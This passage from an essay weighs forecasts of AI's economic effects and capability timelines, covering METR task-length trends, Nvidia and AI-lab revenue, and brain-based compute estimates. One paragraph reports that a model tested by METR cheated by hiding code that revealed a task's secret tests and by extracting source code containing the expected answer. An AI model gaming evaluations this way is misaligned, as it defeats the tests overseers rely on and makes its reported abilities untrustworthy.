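Merali also mistakenly enters a productivity gain of 175% where the formula requires a cost saving, which can't be more than 100%. A worker who is 175% more productive needs 36% of the time, so the saving is 64% and the result falls from 20% to about 7%. That is still ten times Acemoglu's figure. Of that tenfold difference, a factor of 4.3 comes from dropping the 23%, and only 2.4 comes from everything about the models' performance. With the 23% put back, Merali's improving models would raise productivity by 1.7% in ten years.

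Neither assumption about profitability is well supported. Merali treats every exposed task as profitable because running a model costs almost nothing next to a professional's wage. That is true, but it leaves out the cost of checking and adaptation. Acemoglu's 23%, as *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out, comes from Svanberg and colleagues. It describes vision systems that each firm pays for alone, and there is little reason to expect the same figure for language models. With the same study's 88% for systems sold to whole industries, his estimate would have been 2.7%.

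Both calculations also hold the exposed share at 19.9% for ten years, although better models will surely be able to do more tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues more broadly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% in the next three years, about twice what Acemoglu expects for the economy in ten years. Most of them have seen no effect so far, so their forecast is based more on hope than on measured gains.

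### Whether better AI removes the obstacles

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that new AI methods can appear quickly, but that adoption is only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

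Health care is the standard example of a field where higher accuracy alone doesn't get an AI system deployed. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the obstacles a hospital would face in using a system that reads scans better than most radiologists. Regulators have to approve it as a medical device, insurers need a billing code for it, and it is unclear who pays if it misses a tumour. The European Union's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk, which adds further duties.

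The opposing view, which AI Frontiers traces to forecasters at Goldman Sachs, is that firms and investors clear such obstacles once there is enough money to be made. Unlike electricity, AI could also speed up its own adoption, for instance by doing the compliance work.

This argument gets stronger as AI becomes more general. A system that could read the accounts department's manuals and ask the clerk about odd cases would need about as much adaptation as a new employee, so *F* would be small even for a firm with 5,000 invoices a year. If it also reliably asked for help when it needed it, the clerk would have much less to check. Such a system would remove most of the costs in the invoice example, but the firm would still be liable for a wrong payment. A long record of few mistakes would make that liability cheaper to insure, though even a very good system would need time to build one.

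I therefore expect the slow view to hold longest in licensed professions and to fail first in ordinary office work, where the obstacles are mostly costs that better AI reduces.

AI Frontiers proposes watching whether AI spreads into regulated sectors such as health care. By that test, the barriers look weaker than the slow view suggests. In Kent Applied's figures, AI use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, faster than in business as a whole. But the Census question covers AI use in any business function, so a clinic that uses a chatbot to draft appointment letters counts the same as one that uses AI to read X-rays.

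## Extending trends over time: task length and revenue

A forecaster can also plot an outcome over time and extend the trend, without modeling the steps from compute to deployment. This requires no assumptions about how loss relates to task success or what it costs to connect a model to a firm's accounting software. It does require an outcome that has been measured consistently for several years. Few such measures exist for AI, and forecasters mostly use the length of tasks that models can complete and the revenue that AI generates.

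### How METR measures task length

METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The estimate, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes, takes four steps:

1. METR collects software and research tasks. In the first version, they took people between one second and 16 hours.
2. People with relevant skills attempt the tasks. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.
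3. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results.

The curve has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant *h* is the 50% time horizon, because at *t* = *h* the right side is zero and *p* is 50%. The horizon counts a skilled person's time, and the model itself may need only a few minutes.

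In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |

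Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates with new results, puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

### When models reach month-long tasks

These points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the line's slope depends on the starting year. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

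A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The horizon has to double five times to reach that from 5.3 hours, which takes 980 days on the slowest trend and 440 on the fastest. The last column of the table uses the same doubling times but starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which was four hours in early 2026.

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
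|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 | early 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 | early 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 | summer 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the date by 17 months, and the choice between 50% and 80% success moves it by roughly another half year. Each row's date is also uncertain. For the trend since 2023, METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days gives dates from May 2027 to February 2028.

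The argument for the fast trend is that it fits the newest models. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and even an 89-day doubling time would have predicted a horizon of just under 10 hours for Opus 4.6.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute. When RL uses 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a developer can increase RL compute tenfold and raise the total by only a third. The next tenfold increase would more than triple the total. If the speed-up came from increasing RL compute while it was still a small part of the total, it can't last long.

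Some of the speed-up may also come from measuring AI ability by how long tasks take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates how difficulty for AI rises with human time, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small improvement carried models through that range quickly. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, although the proportional increase is smaller. This can't explain all of the speed-up, because the horizon still doubled about every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which were both already past the easy range.

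### A task suite that ran out of long tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as "nearly saturated", and METR treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. METR also corrected a modelling error that had raised some recent horizon values by up to about a fifth.

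Cheating makes the newest results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed one task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested on the same agent software, and the estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR counts the cheating attempts.

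METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the dates in the table by three and a half to eight months, less than the choice of starting year does. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested. If so, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

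In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where a task requires judgement. When models had to design new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

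### From software to other work

The horizon describes software and research tasks, most of which have answers a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, because AI's abilities vary widely between kinds of work. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, the best systems had a horizon of under two minutes when the software horizon was about an hour, a gap of about five doublings. Even if both horizons double every 131 days, AI's horizon on office software would trail its horizon on programming by almost two years.

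AI may be further behind on real work inside AI companies than this comparison suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on how often AI succeeds at their own staff's tasks. It estimates the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasts that extend METR's trend using a general index of AI capability are 41 times as high as the Google estimate and 33 times as high as the OpenAI one. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

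Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who don't know the project, and someone who does may need only a tenth of the time. The messiness of real work could easily explain the remaining factor of three or four. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because researchers probably hand over more difficult work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length. For a firm that wants to know what AI will do for its staff, these figures still deserve more weight than the benchmark because they come from work that somebody needed done.

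### Erdil's revenue calculation

Money avoids some of these problems, because a customer who pays for AI has presumably taken the cost of checking and correcting it into account. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used revenue to estimate when AI will be able to do all remote work:

1. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Together this makes about $7.4 trillion a year.
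2. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so the same share worldwide would be about $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.
3. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI runs on, would reach $20 trillion a year in seven to eight years if its revenue kept growing at a constant rate.

He prefers Nvidia's revenue to AI developers' revenue because Nvidia is a public company that publishes quarterly accounts, and because its customers include large technology firms as well as AI labs.

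Erdil expects Nvidia's revenue growth rate to fall. Since early 2023, the company's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter, and extending that linear trend would put full automation of remote work centuries away. He considers this too pessimistic and favours a path between linear and exponential growth, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His median estimate for full automation of remote work is about 20 years, and he gives a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

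His main precedent is the internet. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since.

Erdil also rejects the usual reason for expecting faster growth, that AI will soon automate AI research and so improve itself. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that more researchers, human or artificial, would soon run short of computing power for experiments. Many improvements in algorithms work only at large scale, so they can't replace growth in computing power. He admits these arguments are not very strong and puts the chance of a tenfold acceleration within the decade at about 10%.

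### Nvidia's revenue since then

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Four such quarters would total $463 billion. The table compares that total with Erdil's three paths, which start from $157 billion, four times Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025. The intermediate path starts at the same growth rate as the geometric one.

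| Path | Growth rate when revenue doubles | Reaches $20 trillion | Annual rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Halves | After centuries | $297 billion |
| Intermediate | Falls by 30% | After decades | $370–400 billion |
| Geometric | Stays the same | 2032–2033 | $450–530 billion |
| Nvidia's reported revenue | | | $463 billion |

The slowdown has not come yet. Revenue is within the range of the geometric path, and growth is now faster than the linear trend Erdil saw. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives $96.2 billion for the previous quarter, so annualized revenue rose by $78 billion in three months, about four times his linear pace. Nvidia expects $130 billion next quarter, which would be a 12% rise, compared with 20% in the latest quarter.

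This counts against the linear path and somewhat against the intermediate one. It is weak evidence about the 2030s, because Nvidia has completed fewer than two of the seven doublings in the calculation, and internet revenue doubled about ten times before it slowed.

AI developers' revenue has grown faster, though the figures are unaudited and less reliable. OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July.

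The two latest figures total about $135 billion, which would have to double a little more than seven times to reach $20 trillion. OpenAI's revenue has been doubling about every five months, and at that rate the two companies' combined revenue would reach $20 trillion in 2029. At Nvidia's growth rate, it would take until about the end of 2033.

### Why revenue doesn't count automated tasks

Revenue tracks deployment more closely than benchmark scores do, because a model can score well without anyone buying it. Nvidia's revenue is a less direct measure, because its customers buy chips for work they expect to sell later. Its sales would also grow during a boom that ended in a collapse.

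Neither series measures how many tasks AI does without human help. A subscription brings in the same amount whether the clerk uses the model to match every invoice, to check her own matches, or not at all. When AI takes over a task, its price may also be far below the wage it replaces. In the earlier invoice example, a match costs $2.00 in wages but 5 cents with a model. If all remote work became that cheap, AI could do all $20 trillion of it for $500 billion a year, not much more than Nvidia already earns.

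Erdil's threshold therefore depends on AI costing roughly as much as people when it first becomes able to do the last tasks, which he argues it will. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as multi-step online research. Newly automated tasks tend to need more computation, so he expects this speed advantage to keep shrinking. He uses the computing power of human brains to estimate the total computation required.

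He also points out that in early 2025 AI earned only about $10,000 a year for each high-end chip in use, close to world output per person. This supports his view about the average chip, but an average doesn't show whether some automated tasks are cheap and others expensive. A forecaster can't work out the number of automated tasks from revenue without knowing their prices.

### How dated forecasts have fared

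Forecasts of benchmark results have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its survey that spring, the median expert still expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

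A forecast for METR's own measure also looks low, or at best about right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a prediction of a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026, with a range from about 15 hours (the 20th percentile) to about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview passed the bottom of the range soon afterwards. METR's old task suite couldn't distinguish 24 hours from 40.

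AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has had a more mixed record. It assumed that horizons would grow faster than exponentially, and its curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon that August was 25 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread by the user tdo, one commenter called this strong evidence against the scenario's forecasting model and couldn't see how an AI with a horizon eight times longer would appear that year. None did, but Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months later.

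The later part of the curve is much steeper. According to Naam, AI on that curve should already be completing tasks that take months, which he calculates is over 100 times longer than the tasks it can complete in real work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks progress is several months ahead of the scenario, because AI already seems to be doubling the pace of research at Anthropic. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, told readers in November that the "intelligence explosion" would probably come in 2027 "after all".

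The forecasters disagree partly because they are grading different predictions. AI 2027's predictions were a few months too early for a software benchmark, possibly too late for the speed of AI research, and far too optimistic about the length of task that AI companies can actually delegate.

### What a choice of trend assumes

Extending a trend over time means assuming that whatever has driven it will continue at the same pace. If investment in compute halves, a scaling law can give a new estimate of loss, but a doubling time has no term for investment. The starting year also involves an assumption, since a forecaster who fits the trend from 2019 treats the recent speed-up as temporary, while one who fits it from 2024 expects it to last.

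The causes of these trends may already be changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's own index of its models' benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration and attributes most of it to AI's help with research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

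Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If METR is right, progress could outpace even the 89-day trend. If spending is the main cause, the trend will last only as long as investors keep increasing their spending.

A trend also has to measure something close to what the forecaster wants to predict. Matching an invoice takes a clerk four minutes, and GPT-4o already had a time horizon of five to six minutes in 2024, so extending METR's trend doesn't predict when an accounts department will hand this work over to AI.

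## The case for estimating from theory

Trends in task length and revenue describe work that AI already does. If every model so far has scored zero on a task, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. In March 2025, Erdil proposed that forecasters estimate the resources such a task requires, using the human brain as evidence of how much is enough.

### Were the failed forecasts extrapolations?

Erdil begins with people whose picture of future AI was the AI of their own time:

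- In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in 20 years. Extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away.
- In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks for which a programmer could write rules covering every contingency. Neural networks have since learned many tasks without anybody writing the rules.
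- The book *Prediction Machines* described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Language models do work by prediction, but few readers would have guessed that a good enough predictor of text could write programs.
- In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table in the Harvard Business Review of what AI could and couldn't do. It left out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

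None of these people extrapolated from a series of measurements. Hanson came closest, but his data were experts' impressions of progress. Ng was describing the AI of 2016, not forecasting 2025. The examples are good evidence that resemblance to today's systems is a poor guide to what AI will learn next, but they provide little evidence about fitted trends in test scores, which have worked fairly well over short periods.

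Erdil also claims that most of the future gains lie in tasks AI cannot yet do, and a calculation supports this. Suppose AI did some of the work at no cost and the freed workers spread evenly over the rest. Output would rise by 25% if AI did a fifth of all work, double if it did half, and be ten times as high if it did nine-tenths. Erdil therefore objects that Acemoglu's estimate holds the share of exposed tasks fixed.

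However, more tasks gain a trend as new tests such as the Remote Labor Index appear. Forecasters need theory mainly to predict when AI will first succeed at a task.

### Resources that are known to be enough

The brain can do every cognitive task that people are paid for, so the resources that produced it must be sufficient. Erdil lists four:

| Resource | Sufficient amount | Where the figure comes from | Does AI have it? |
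|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Activity of the brain's synapses | Yes |
| Training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | A billion seconds (about 30 years) at that speed | Yes, since about 2023 |
| Training data | What a person takes in over a lifetime of learning | Human experience | For most tasks |
| Training algorithm | Under 100 MB, found with under 10⁴⁵ FLOP of search | Size of the genome, and physical limits on useful computation during evolution | No |

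The estimate of the brain's computing speed comes from a count of its synapses, the connections between neurons. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) assumes the brain has 100 trillion synapses that each fire between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing is equivalent to about one arithmetic operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about as much as one high-end AI chip.

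The last row depends on an argument about the genome. At one byte per synapse, a brain holds about 100 terabytes, while the genome holds less than one gigabyte. Genes therefore can't store what an adult knows, only how to build a brain and how it learns. On this view, a person's life corresponds to a training run, and evolution to the researchers' search for a better training method.

AI systems already have as much compute and data as a person, but they still can't do everything a person can. Erdil concludes that they lack the right algorithm, so the date of human-level AI depends on how long it takes to find that algorithm.

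### From 10⁴⁵ FLOP to a 10% chance

Erdil treats the search as something that uses up computation. He guesses that AI developers have spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total so far, and that the total will grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Somewhere between the present total and 10⁴⁵ lies the amount that is enough. He assumes a log-uniform distribution, which means that each tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The chance of success is then

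$$P = \frac{\log_{10} g}{\log_{10} C_{max} - \log_{10} C_0}$$

where *C*₀ is the total so far, *g* its growth, and *C*max the upper bound. From 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ there are 15 tenfold increases, and a thousandfold growth covers three of them, so *P* is 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong. He thinks the true figure is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute for training and running the model.

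Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Chance by 2030 | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's inputs, starting from 10³⁰ | 20% | 10% |
| Start from 10²⁶ | 16% | 8% |
| Compute grows 100-fold | 13% | 7% |
| Compute grows 10,000-fold | 27% | 13% |
| Upper bound of 10⁴⁰ | 30% | 15% |
| Upper bound of 10³⁵ | 60% | 30% |
| Early increases likelier, falling steadily to zero at 10⁴⁵ | 36% | 18% |
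| Late increases likelier, rising steadily from zero at 10³⁰ | 4% | 2% |

The total compute used so far hardly affects the estimate, although Erdil is unsure of it by a factor of 10,000. The upper bound and the shape of the distribution matter much more, and there is little evidence for either. Evolution worked by random mutation, so engineers might need only a tiny fraction of the upper bound of 10⁴⁵ FLOP. But nobody knows how to set up such a search, and the bound assumes that somebody does.

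The estimate depends most on the logarithmic scale, which treats every tenfold increase in compute as equally likely to be the decisive one. If every FLOP were equally likely instead, the chance of human-level AI by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. A log scale is the usual choice when people don't know even the order of magnitude, and it is sensible here. The resulting 10% expresses ignorance, but it does count against treating human-level AI by 2030 as impossible.

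### Moravec's paradox and the order of tasks

That calculation is about AI that can do everything a brain can, so it can't be used to predict when AI will learn a single task such as matching invoices. To predict which tasks AI will learn first, Erdil uses Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over a very long time, whereas abstract thought is recent and seems hard only because people are bad at it.

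Erdil adds that for evolution to have improved a skill much, the skill must be old and must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Data matters too, because AI can make up for a worse algorithm by training on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. He expects AI to learn a task early if evolution did little to optimise it and data is plentiful.

Nobody can measure how strongly evolution selected for a skill, but one proposal is to use the gap between typical and excellent performers as a rough proxy. A wider gap would suggest weaker selection. Mathematicians, for example, differ greatly in how much they achieve, while almost everybody can walk.

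In December 2024 he used this reasoning to predict early automation of software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, art that doesn't need manual skill, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later.

The rapid growth in METR's time horizon suggests that software has gone as he predicted. But extrapolation would have led to the same prediction, because models were already writing code in 2024. Models were far worse at operating office software than at programming, even though people find office software easy, which also fits the paradox.

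AI has had mixed results in art and in the abstract parts of research. On the Remote Labor Index, agents produced acceptable logos and sound effects but failed most projects in 3D modelling and video. METR credits AI with speeding up research at Anthropic, but found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By Moravec's reasoning, philosophy should have been easy for AI because it is among the most recent and abstract human skills.

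In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether. He points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for computers is almost guaranteed.

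This objection is strong against the paradox as a saying but weaker against Erdil's version, which doesn't claim that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. He thinks brains and neural networks work in basically similar ways, so he expects some underlying positive correlation between the two kinds of difficulty. His argument also doesn't cover stock prices, because the brain can't predict them either.

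The history of computer vision is harder for Erdil to explain. Sight is ancient and vital to survival, yet computers became much better at recognising objects in photographs around 2012, years before they could write fluent English. Narayanan adds that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. Erdil can reply that labelled photographs were plentiful and that recognising objects is only part of seeing. But if a shortage or surplus of data can explain every exception, the theory is of little use for predicting the next one.

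Narayanan suggests that the limit on reasoning may be the lack of a way to check it. A chess program gets instant, accurate feedback on millions of games, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly and accurately. The lack of feedback explains the philosophy result better than evolution does. This explanation is also compatible with Erdil's general method, which counts feedback among the resources a task requires.

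Erdil's two signs lead to opposite predictions about matching invoices. Bookkeeping is too recent for evolution to have shaped it, so a model should learn it early. But most trained clerks are about equally good at matching, which by his other sign suggests that the task is hard for a model. Erdil admits that this second sign doesn't always work, and evolutionary age is probably the better guide here.

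### How uncertain the brain estimates are

Erdil's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second agrees with the most thorough study of the question. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- Count what the brain's parts do, and estimate the computation needed to imitate them.
- Take a part whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
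- Use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.
- Infer computation from how much information moves around the brain, a method he discusses only briefly.

Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. Estimates for simulating a brain in biological detail are much higher. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, from 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons to 10²⁵ for a model that includes the brain's chemistry.

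At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 30 years of learning would take 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times Erdil's figure. That would weaken his claim that AI had enough training compute by about 2023, but it would barely affect his 10%, which depends on the bound from evolution.

Carlsmith also warns that his estimates don't imply that human-level AI will arrive soon. They cover the speed needed to run a system that already has the right software, and creating that software may be very hard. Training one image classifier took a billion times as much computation as using it to classify a single picture.

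Yudkowsky (2021) makes the objection more general in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on the available computing power, how fast knowledge about building AI grows, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing power, but they know little about the growth of knowledge and almost nothing about how it changes the power required. He adds that biology is inefficient, so engineers who knew what they were doing could build a mind with less computation than the brain uses, possibly far less.

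### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to turn such estimates into dates is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She used several "biological anchors" to guess how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. They range from the compute a human brain uses from birth to adulthood to the compute all animals' nervous systems used over evolution. She then estimated when developers could afford each amount, allowing for improvements in algorithms.

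In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said her estimate of the compute required spans about 22 orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's summary, she spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

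A range that wide sounds useless, but effective compute grows so fast that a tenfold mistake in an anchor moves the date by only a year or two. A mistake in the growth rate does more damage. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from 2026, compares Cotra's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI:

| | Cotra's assumption | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from better algorithms, per year | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
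| Growth in effective compute, per year | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to grow by 12 orders of magnitude at that rate | 22 years | 12 years |

Cotra predicted the spending on data centres and the fall in the price of computing fairly well. She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered that estimate because progress on a narrow test probably overstates general progress, as Barnett also warned. But algorithms for the most advanced models improved faster than those for the image test. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

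The mistake that pushed Cotra's date back the most was therefore an extrapolation. Her anchors come from theory, but turning them into a date requires a rate of progress, which has to come from a trend. Erdil's 10% also depends on a trend, the thousandfold growth in compute, so the choice between theory and extrapolation is less stark than his essay suggests.

The anchors remain untested, since nobody has trained a transformative model. Past data would also do little to test a distribution as wide as Erdil's. Someone applying his method when developers had used 10²⁰ FLOP would have given a 40% chance of success by 10³⁰. Developers haven't succeeded, but the method gave that outcome a 60% chance, so their failure is hardly evidence for or against it.

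Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on when AI could arrive. He had already written in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the method was less trustworthy than climate modelling, which has decades of expert work behind it, but still gave the best estimate available. The method does hold up better as a limit, because if compute keeps growing past even the largest anchors and AI still can't do what people do, something must be badly wrong with the idea that compute is what matters.

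### The record of Moravec and Kurzweil

Forecasters have been deriving dates from the brain's computing power for about 50 years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

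Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the computer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that power. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible but had no independent measurement of it.

His estimates changed several times. The table follows his own account, Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, except for the 2010 date, which comes from Yudkowsky's essay:

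| Time of estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1980s | 10¹³ | Supercomputer | About 2010 |
| 1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020–2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

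The early dates assumed large public projects that never happened, so they didn't get a fair test. The later hardware forecasts were good, even cautious. Several supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s. By Carlsmith's figures, $10,000 in 2020 bought a chip with about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, ten times what Moravec had expected for that price.

Human-level AI did not arrive with the 10¹³-operation supercomputer. Moravec argued in 1998 that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he noted in 2004 that such supercomputers weren't available for robotics. This is a reasonable defence, but the same estimate of the brain can then give dates 20 years apart, depending on whether the date is set by the first supercomputer or by the first affordable machine.

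In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second and used Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, to predict human-level AI in 2029. He expected a computer costing about $6,000 to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2019, according to Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019). The blog found that a high-end desktop computer of that year was about 1,000 times too slow. Carlsmith's chip delivered about 1/300 of the speed per dollar that Kurzweil predicted.

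Kurzweil's wider record for 2019 is also poor. Volunteers graded 105 predictions he made in 1999 for that year and judged more than half of them false, though many of the worst concerned virtual reality, which is unrelated to the brain's computing power. His 2029 date could still prove right, and many forecasters now find it more plausible than Cotra's 2052. But that wouldn't vindicate his hardware curve, which was off by a factor of hundreds.

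### Comparing the world's chips with its brains

Theory doesn't always lead to early dates. Cotra's median was about 20 years later than many people now expect. A month after his March essay, Erdil used another comparison with the brain, along with Nvidia's revenue, to support his median estimate of 20 years until remote work is fully automated.

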